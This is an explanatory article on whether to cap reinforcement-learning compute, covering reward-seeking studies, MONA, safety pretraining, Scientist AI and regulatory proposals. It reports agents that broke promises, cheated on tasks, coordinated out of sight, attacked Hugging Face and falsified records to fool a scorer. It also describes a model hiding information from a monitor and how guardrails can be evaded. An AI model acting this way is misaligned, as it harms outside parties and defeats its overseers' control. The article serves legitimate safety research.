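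Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same things while the grader rewards what the developer wants. Their behaviour differs when the grader is wrong or absent. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, measured the tendency by changing what a model had learned about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

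They started with two copies of the same model. They trained one copy on invented articles, papers and textbook passages in which the grader rewards some feature $f$ while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

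$G$ is the grader and $D$ the other authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. A model that ignores both has a gap near zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points. The researchers put the information into training documents because a capable model might realise it was being tested if its prompt stated the preference. The reversal also helps rule out that the documents merely drew the model's attention to the feature.

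They applied the method to checkpoints from a run of capability-focused RL on o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and was then given a task it could finish only with that tool. At a late checkpoint, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. At an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

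The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to this 87 per cent before it saw any documents. It was already behaving much as if the grader wanted the task finished at any cost.

The checkpoints also moved towards the grader's preferences on harmless choices of coding style as RL went on, averaged over 14 evaluations, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so RL had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

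They also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety lab, had trained to reward-hack. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 33 to 86 points. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller change for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the hacking less deeply.

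The o3 result comes closest of the published experiments to supporting a limit on the amount of RL, because the same model became more reward-seeking as its training continued. But later checkpoints also had more exposure to any loopholes in the environments and any grading mistakes, so the comparison can't show whether an equally long run with better environments would also have made the model more reward-seeking. The result also covers only one line of models, and safety training might have changed it.

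*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after outcome-based RL. The study was a project for a training course, so it should not be given too much weight. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL for the tendency to appear, which would fit the idea that the amount of RL matters. Equally, its training environments may have offered less to gain from studying the grader.

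### Variety in training

Theoretical work offers a reason why reward-seeking might grow even without badly built environments. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of strategies. In the textbook version of RL, the pressure on the model's preference $z_i$ for strategy $i$ is:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(R_i - J)$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the model uses the strategy, $R_i$ is the strategy's average reward and $J$ is the average reward over all strategies. Training most strongly reinforces strategies that the model already uses often, provided they earn more than the average reward.

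The number of training environments can determine whether reinforcement learning favours a trick that works in only one environment or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a model tries the trick in 10 per cent of attempts in that one environment and shows the habit in 0.1 per cent of attempts in every environment, and that both beat the average score by the same margin when used. If 10 environments share a fixed total number of attempts equally, training reinforces the trick in proportion to $0.1 \times 1/10 = 0.01$ and the habit in proportion to 0.001, so it reinforces the trick ten times as strongly. If 1,000 environments share the same total, the figure for the trick falls to $0.1 \times 1/1{,}000 = 0.0001$ while the figure for the habit stays at 0.001, so training reinforces the habit ten times as strongly.

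*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if training is varied enough. Multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends the idea beyond toy models. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tested it on several RL pipelines. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

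Because compute was held fixed, the finding complicates the case for a cap. If a greater variety of environments makes models more reward-seeking, a developer could stay under the limit and still produce a more reward-seeking model by spreading its attempts over thousands of new environments. In practice, compute and variety have probably grown together, since a developer with more compute needs more tasks to use it on. A tight cap might therefore reduce variety too, but only as a side effect.

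The same equation shows why a model's starting point matters. Geodesic, an alignment research group, has used a toy model to study how a model's initial strategies shape what RL teaches it. A strategy that the model already favours gets more practice and more reward, so the model comes to favour it even more. If two ways of thinking lead to equally good results, the score does not favour the better-intentioned one. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning determine which one the model favours when RL begins. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of RL and end up with quite different models.

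### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, a concrete example of what had worried many people about RL. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood.

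Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Each agent in the evaluation was told to hack a program using one specified weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and came to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if it noticed the cheating. They were wrong, but much of what they did afterwards was aimed at getting around this check.

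The investigators had AI agents label the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and an attacker could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, so the exact counts are uncertain.

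The agents usually understood that they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human or report the activity outside, and none of those agents did so. But Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they disguised what they had done, they were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Redwood described this as score-seeking rather than part of a longer-term scheme.

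This behaviour looks a lot like the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, including the way the agents acted on mistaken beliefs about their grader. But several agents sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the others, which fits less well with a model that seeks only a high score for itself. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training some agents to collaborate might explain this, but the investigators did not look into it.

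They could not say how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, which also withheld some details of how it had trained the internal model. The incident therefore can't show whether the same model with a tenth of the RL would have behaved better. It is better evidence about the agents' working conditions, which included impossible tasks, budgets that in some cases lasted for days, and a way to reach one another. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May. Training may therefore have rewarded some of the same conduct before the evaluation began, though the published findings don't establish that.

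The transcripts also bear on the argument about oversight. Investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives largely because the agents wrote them down. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Even so, the excerpts were hard to follow without a lot of context, and the investigators needed other AI agents to interpret them. Being able to read the reasoning afterward also doesn't show that a monitor could stop an attack in progress.

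### More RL or worse environments

OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their RL environments as a source of the trouble when they explained the training pauses that followed the summer's incidents, Nolan reports. A rough calculation shows how the quality of environments and the amount of RL combine. The number of times that training rewards a cheat is approximately:

$$H = N \times s \times q$$

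$N$ is the number of attempts, $s$ is the share of them made on tasks with a loophole, and $q$ is the chance that the model finds and uses the loophole. With 10 million attempts, 2 per cent of them on tasks with a loophole, and a 5 per cent chance of using it, training rewards cheating 10,000 times. Capping the attempts at 1 million reduces this to 1,000. Closing nine-tenths of the loopholes has the same effect, and the model can still learn from all 10 million attempts.

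If cheating were the whole problem, repairing training environments would be a much better policy than limiting RL. Anthropic has some evidence that such repairs work. In its September 2026 assessment of cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems, the company found no single root cause, but it found that the biased reasoning involved had declined across its production models over time. It tentatively attributes the decline to updated RL and alignment environments. SemiAnalysis estimates that the share of compute going to post-training rose steeply over roughly the same period. If the amount of RL were the main cause, one might have expected the reasoning to get worse. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its pre-release checks had missed misalignment this severe.

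RL can also improve a model's conduct directly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewards traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, in which it made 51,200 attempts at answering prompts. The model improved on alignment tests outside its training and better resisted prompts meant to push it into a bad persona. Results on other models were much weaker, which the researchers attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. A limit on all RL would also restrict this kind of training.

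Better environments may not be enough, for two reasons. Anthropic warns that reward hacking in RL is becoming harder to reduce, and a more capable model will tend to find loopholes that its designers missed, which raises $q$ in the formula. A cap doesn't necessarily prevent that, because better pretraining can also raise $q$. Højmark and colleagues expect models with more awareness of their situation to discover reward-seeking more easily even if RL compute stays the same.

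The better argument for limiting the amount of reinforcement learning is that even a perfect grader, which would not reward cheating, would still reward a model that does the right thing only because it expects the grader to approve. Training cannot penalise such a model, called a reward-seeker, as long as it correctly predicts what the grader will approve. If long runs in well-built environments still produce reward-seekers, fixing the environments will make models behave better under observation but will not solve the underlying problem.

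Experiments could test whether they do. A developer could train the same base model in four ways, with short and long RL runs in environments with known loopholes and in carefully repaired ones, and measure the grader gap in each. A large gap after the long run in repaired environments would be strong evidence for a cap on RL compute. A gap that appeared only in environments with loopholes would favour working on the environments instead. None of the studies described here varied run length and environment quality separately, so the case for limiting RL compute still rests mainly on a trend within one o3 training run.

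## Training methods that could take its place

If developers limit RL, they will look for other ways to recover the lost capability, and the limit will achieve little if those methods have the same faults. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, some of which could supply part of that capability, while others mainly shape a model's behavior. No published experiment shows a substitute matching outcome-based RL on long agent tasks.

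### Larger systems built from imitation

The most cautious option is to train models only by imitation. The developer trains the model on human text and worked examples, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining, so that it responds roughly as a capable person would. Any further capability comes from a scaffold, a surrounding program that can have the model reason in writing, give it tools such as a search engine, and divide large jobs into small ones. To review a 300-page contract, one copy of the model could list the important questions, thirty copies could each read ten pages with those questions in mind, and a final copy could combine their notes. People can read everything the copies write to one another.

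Running so many copies is expensive, so the developer may distil the system by training a single model to reproduce its answers. That model can then serve as the component of a stronger system. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, considers written reasoning and task decomposition the most plausible route from models weaker than people to superhuman systems that people can trust.

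Christiano doubts that imitation is good enough for the distillation step, because it hurts performance and teaches odd habits. For example, if the full system spends an hour checking invoices and then writes that the total is correct, a model that copies the final answer learns to write the same thing without checking anything. The search-tool experiment by Zhai and colleagues provides a little evidence that imitation hurts performance. The imitation-trained model solved slightly fewer hard questions than the base model it started from, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

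Imitation can also teach a model bad goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that people write to achieve goals, so a model that imitates their writing picks up some of those goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add that a pure imitator could outperform people, since many copies can work in parallel and exchange information quickly. Even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in such a system.

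A scaffold that picks answers by their results brings back the hazards of RL. Suppose a model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts at a coding task, and the cheats get the highest scores. If the scaffold makes 128 attempts and submits the best-scoring one, it submits a cheat with probability $1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 0.72$.

The developer might also keep only the attempts that pass the tests and train the model to imitate those, a method called expert iteration. With a score $R$ of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average first update is:

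$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid R=1\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}{P(R=1)} = \frac{\nabla J}{J}$$

This is the ordinary RL update divided by the pass rate $J$. It points in the same direction, so it reinforces successful cheats just as RL would, even though the software only trains the model to imitate examples. Christiano lists expert iteration among the ways that reward hacking could persist under a ban on RL. An imitation-based system avoids the problem only if nobody uses results to choose what it submits or what it learns from.

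### Scoring the steps

Process-based RL keeps the rollouts and updates of ordinary RL but changes what earns a reward. An overseer scores each action on whether it seems like a good idea, regardless of what happens afterward. The overseer can be a person or another model, and may read a justification or a debate first.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary RL agent in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later:

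$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. A MONA agent maximises only

$$r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing by setting up a trick in one step that pays off in another.

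In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how thoroughly they covered the problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and the model's code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with the total, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2.0 for trivial ones, so it pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA credits that step with only the 1 point for the tests, so it doesn't push the model towards trivial ones.

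The results matched this reasoning. Across ten repeats, the ordinary RL models learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and scored well on them. The MONA models scored lower in training but wrote better code, as measured by high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same feedback. However, the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

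The second experiment was about hidden reasoning. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The ordinary RL model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described one Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the teacher's nationality, to English, it stressed how little disposable income the teacher had. The monitor did not detect this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary RL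 model still encoded it in tone, so the penalty probably did not teach the model to hide the information. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before RL began.

The third experiment used a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The game ended once a camera detected a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by blocking the camera with one of them first. If this took 20 extra steps, the agent would lose 0.2 points and gain 1, so an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do it. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

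Farquhar and colleagues also found that the method is easy to undermine. They replaced the overseer's opinion of each loan summary with the result of giving the summary to a fixed copy of the decision model. Nationality again influenced the decisions, because the summary writer learned what tone would sway the fixed model. An overseer who tries out a plan before approving it therefore reintroduces outcome-based RL.

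Even when run well, MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The length of a step also matters, since treating a whole day's work as one step and scoring it at the end would be ordinary outcome-based RL. The agent still has a reason to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. Reward-seeking, the tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, could therefore persist in a model that has never been rewarded for a multi-step cheat.

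It is unclear how much MONA would limit a model's capabilities. In the coding experiment, MONA improved real performance because the ordinary RL model had learned to cheat. In general, though, a MONA agent can't learn a good strategy unless its overseer can see the strategy's value in advance. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. For the systems of early 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA and preferred better monitoring. Long tasks would also need a lot of judging, since a single attempt at a software-engineering task can take hundreds of turns. The overseer would almost certainly be another model, with weaknesses that the agent could learn to exploit.

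### Christiano and Cohen on changing the objective

Christiano has argued that process-based RL is about as safe as imitation learning and has a better chance of keeping up with rivals. In both methods, people or trusted models judge what good behaviour looks like, and training never rewards a model for the results of its actions. But process-based RL lets a model find its own way of satisfying the overseer, which avoids some of the damage that imitation does. Christiano guessed that using it for distillation would cut the probability of a disqualifying performance gap by perhaps 30 per cent, compared with imitation alone. He still thought it might not be competitive enough, in which case developers would have to start rewarding some outcomes, with care.

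Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed in part but was stricter about what counts as a consequence. If an overseer scores a model's business plan after discussing it with a large group of people and AI assistants, the model has in effect acted on that group, and training can reward it for steering the discussion. Cohen would prefer to get superhuman performance from written reasoning and decomposition, without RL.

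They also disagreed about how best to make an imitation-trained system stronger. Christiano would rather use process-based RL on a smaller model than imitation on a bigger one, because he sees scale itself as a source of risk. Cohen thought changing the objective was more likely to cause trouble than scaling up imitation, although he didn't consider trouble especially likely in either case. This disagreement matters for a cap because a cap would push developers towards larger pretrained models. That is the safer direction if Cohen is right, but if Christiano is right, it could be a mistake to discourage process-based RL along with the outcome-based kind.

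Christiano said he would change his mind if process-based RL turned out to increase the risk of deceptive models at a fixed level of capability. The MONA experiments don't settle this, since they compare MONA with ordinary RL and not with imitation. A fair test would be to train one model by imitation and another by process-based RL until they were equally capable, then measure deception and reward-seeking in both. Until someone runs that test, Christiano's case seems stronger on competitiveness than on safety, because process-based RL still trains a model against a grader and imitation doesn't.

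### Putting safety into pretraining data

Developers can also change what a model learns before any RL begins. They can remove harmful text from the pretraining data or add text that shows AI systems behaving well. Training still minimises next-token loss, but developers hope the resulting base model will be safer.

The filtering is fairly simple. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used language models to rate text on a five-level risk scale. It scored the pretraining data with two kinds of classifier and kept the higher score, so a harmful page would get through only if both missed it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats can keep a model ignorant of the subject even if someone later tampers with the model. Filtering worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. The paper also cites two studies in which models trained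 on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack after safety fine-tuning, perhaps because a model needs some grasp of bad behaviour to avoid it.

Adding good examples appears to improve models' behaviour more. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. For some models, about 1 per cent of the data consisted of invented articles, stories and textbook passages in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. They then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned option and one misaligned option that would help an AI achieve ends such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

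| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers. The benefit also remained after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training, so a developer could try this on an existing model.

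Average scores on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, but scores on two reasoning tests each fell 11 points when training included the documents throughout. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so part of the change may be noise. A bigger limitation is that the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through hours of work with tools, a task that models this small can't do.

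Tice and colleagues did not test their models with outcome-based RL, and later results suggest that the effect is fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter of values, then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same action. Even so, 45,000 tokens of these examples were enough to override the charter, about 4,000 times fewer than were used to teach it. When the researchers used RL in place of supervised fine-tuning, the model relied on the charter's values significantly less.

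*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on synthetic documents could stop models that are rewarded for cheating from becoming more widely misaligned. The training didn't prevent this, and it made the models somewhat more misaligned at the outset, mainly on a test of whether they would disrupt monitoring. Inoculation prompting, which explicitly permits the cheating, still worked. Tice and colleagues had also found that training on synthetic documents didn't protect against this kind of misalignment.

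These results suggest that safety pretraining would be useful alongside a cap on RL compute but a poor substitute for one. If RL weakens good habits from pretraining, a model that gets less RL might keep more of them. But safety pretraining doesn't teach the coding or agent skills that the model would have learned from the missing RL. Developers already combine filtering with heavy RL. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining data, training one teacher model with large-scale RL and another for safety, and merging the two by distillation.

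A more ambitious proposal would replace some RL with text prediction. The developer would label behaviour in the training data as acceptable or unacceptable, train the model to predict both, and prompt the deployed model only for acceptable behaviour. Without a score to maximise, training would not push the model beyond its examples to find loopholes. But the examples are hard to find, because there is no record of how to run a company that nobody has thought of yet, and no founder could write down every thought behind an existing one. RL needs only a way to recognise success, so it can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated.

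### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal goes further and drops both imitation and reward. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. He and his colleagues want it to help with research, check the actions of AI agents, and eventually help people build more capable AI safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, set out the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The first stage rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If a web page contains the sentence "this drug cures migraines", the data records that a certain source wrote this on a certain date. The claim itself becomes a separate statement with an unknown truth value.

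Training then moves the model towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given the data and some initial assumptions. Say the drug starts with a 50 per cent chance of working, and that such a source would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. The right answer is:

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.3}=0.75$$

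This predictor would give the claim a 75 per cent chance, whereas an imitator would tend to repeat it. The predictor would likewise treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about what people write, and would have no reason to adopt the robot's wishes.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it may not favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The predictor can learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours it for causing them. This rules out outcome-based RL on the predictor, and even choosing between saved versions by how well they performed after release.

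A separate guardrail decides whether to release an answer. It compares the predicted probability of some harm $H$ if the system releases the answer with the probability if it stays silent, and withholds the answer when

$$\text{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{release})-\text{logit}\,Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ \ge\ \alpha$$

where $\text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the difference is about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

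The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

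The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the two numbers are small. To suggest that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 separate errors, all in the same direction, to cause severe harm to 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error independently, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. They say they assume independence only for illustration. The assumption favours their argument, because one misconception, such as treating a certain kind of manipulative message as harmless, could cause thousands of the errors at once. Nobody can calculate either number directly, and experiments could show that a proposed value is too low but couldn't prove it right.

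The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is more convincing. Outcome-based RL can raise the share of dangerous models because it rewards whatever gets results, including cheating. Without that reward, there is no obvious reason for training to favor dangerous models. A goal could still form in the network by accident, and the paper acknowledges that it only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model internally believes.

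### A predictor inside an agent

Developers want systems that do things, and a good predictor is easily turned into one. A program proposes many possible actions, asks the predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carries out the best:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\; Q(\text{goal}\mid \text{do}(a))$$

The whole system has a goal, even though the predictor still has none. If the goal is that a program passes its tests, the highest-rated plan may well be to edit the tests. The search also favours plans that the predictor overrates. If the predictor overrates one plan in 1,000, a search of 10,000 will include about ten such plans, and those ten are more likely than the rest to get the highest rating. Selecting by results spoils a scaffold built on an imitation model in the same way.

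The guardrail helps, but it checks one action at a time. If an agent took 1,000 actions that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, every one would pass a threshold of 0.5. If the effects added up, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat safety over a whole deployment as an extra condition that someone must check, and leave agents built on the predictor outside their safety case. Such an agent would still have some advantages over one trained with RL. Its goal would be written in code that people can inspect, and the predictor would not have been trained in a way that rewarded hiding a dangerous plan. Those advantages would shrink if a developer then used outcome-based RL to improve the agent.

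LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of its design as current research. It also states that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of predictions, but it doesn't show that the system could do a day of software work as well as a model trained with RL.

LawZero has made more progress with funding and theory than with published tests. In July 2026, the chip-maker NVIDIA donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). In September, the governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). The safety paper specifies what the data-rewriting stage must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The experiments listed on LawZero's research page test whether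 existing open models can detect changes to their internal activity, not whether a trained Scientist AI works.

Its first product may be a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, rather than a replacement for RL, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Those models would keep all their RL training, and the guardrail would be meant to catch any harmful behavior that resulted.

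### How the methods compare

A developer could combine these methods by pretraining on safer data, using process-based RL for skills that an overseer can judge step by step, and using an independent predictor to screen the agent's actions before it takes them.

| Method | Maturity | Evidence of safety | Capability cost | Remaining use of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built from imitation-trained models | Scaffolds are in wide use, though usually around models that have had RL | Mostly argument; people can read the intermediate work | Probably large on long agent tasks, with higher running costs | None, unless results decide what the system submits or learns from |
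| Process-based RL | Small experiments with two-step language tasks and a grid game | MONA prevented multi-step cheating in all three experiments; single-step cheating and reward-seeking remain possible | Unknown on long tasks; rules out good strategies that the overseer can't foresee | Full use of rollouts and updates, with a different source of reward |
| Safety pretraining | Filtering is in production; researchers have tested added examples on small models | Misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent, but later training can undo such effects | 2 to 4 points on average in one study; does not replace skills learned through RL | Usually combined with ordinary RL |
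| Scientist AI | Theory and early development | A theorem that depends on unproven assumptions | Unknown | No outcome-based RL on the predictor; agents that use or sit behind it may still have plenty |

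## What has been proposed

Very few published proposals single out RL. Most schemes for slowing AI development would limit something else, such as the total computation in a training run, the share of a company's chips used for research, or the use of new models to build their successors. Many of these limits would still affect how much developers use RL, and one of the most prominent would probably increase it.

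### Restricting long-term planners

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* urges developers to avoid capability-focused RL, but it proposes no numerical limit or means of enforcement. The closest regulatory equivalent is *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published in *Science* in 2024. They propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such an agent chooses plans by how well they would serve a goal over a long period. RL agents that plan far ahead are the main example, but the rule would also cover long-term planners built in other ways.

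Cohen and colleagues worry about what an agent would do to stop people from withholding its reward. For illustration, suppose an agent earns 1 point a day, with a 1 per cent chance each day that its operators cut off the reward for good. It can expect about 100 points in total. If an attempt to seize control of the reward had a 10 per cent chance of securing it for 10,000 days, the attempt would have an expected value of 1,000 points. An agent that counts only today's reward would gain nothing by trying, so the danger depends on how far ahead the agent plans as well as on how capable it is.

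Cohen and colleagues prefer a prohibition to a testing requirement because they doubt that anyone could test such an agent safely. A capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. To find out what the agent would do with a real opportunity to escape control, testers would have to give it one. Most later proposals rely instead on evaluations to show when a model has become too dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to Cohen and colleagues' position, since it happened during an evaluation.

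The proposed rule would restrict how far ahead an agent learns to plan through RL, but would not limit the amount of RL. A developer could still use RL to teach a model mathematics, where each attempt ends fairly quickly, but could not use it to train a highly capable agent to run a business for years. Much of today's training falls between these two cases. Spending an hour and a half on one attempt at a software-engineering task is long for a language model, but short for a plan to take control of anything. Regulators would have to decide where "long-term" begins and how much capability is too much.

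A developer could also train a model only on short tasks and then place it inside a program that searches for long-term plans. The combined system would meet the definition, so regulators would have to monitor what companies build around their models as well as how they train them. Because modern agents are built mainly from large pretrained models, controls on the necessary resources would probably cover pretraining too.

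Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a more centralised solution in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). A single institution, backed by its member states, would do all advanced AI development, and the members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Without commercial rivals, the consortium could favour safer architectures even if they were slower to produce results. That might well mean less RL, but the proposal sets no limit on RL and leaves the choice to the consortium. The paper leaves aside whether governments would accept such a moratorium, which is surely the hardest part.

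### Pauses and ceilings on training compute

In *Coordinated Pausing*, another proposal from 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause only if a model failed. The model's developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all resume once they had analysed the problem and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme: public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a legal requirement.

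The trigger is what a model can do, whether or not it learned to do it through RL. A failed test after a long RL run could halt similar runs at every participating company, but until then no company would have to reduce its use of RL. The scheme also depends heavily on the tests. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe.

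The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and allow those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP only under monitoring. Governments would decide together, and the limits would apply whether or not a model had shown dangerous behaviour.

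These ceilings are very low by current standards. Pretraining a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about six times the proposed maximum compute.

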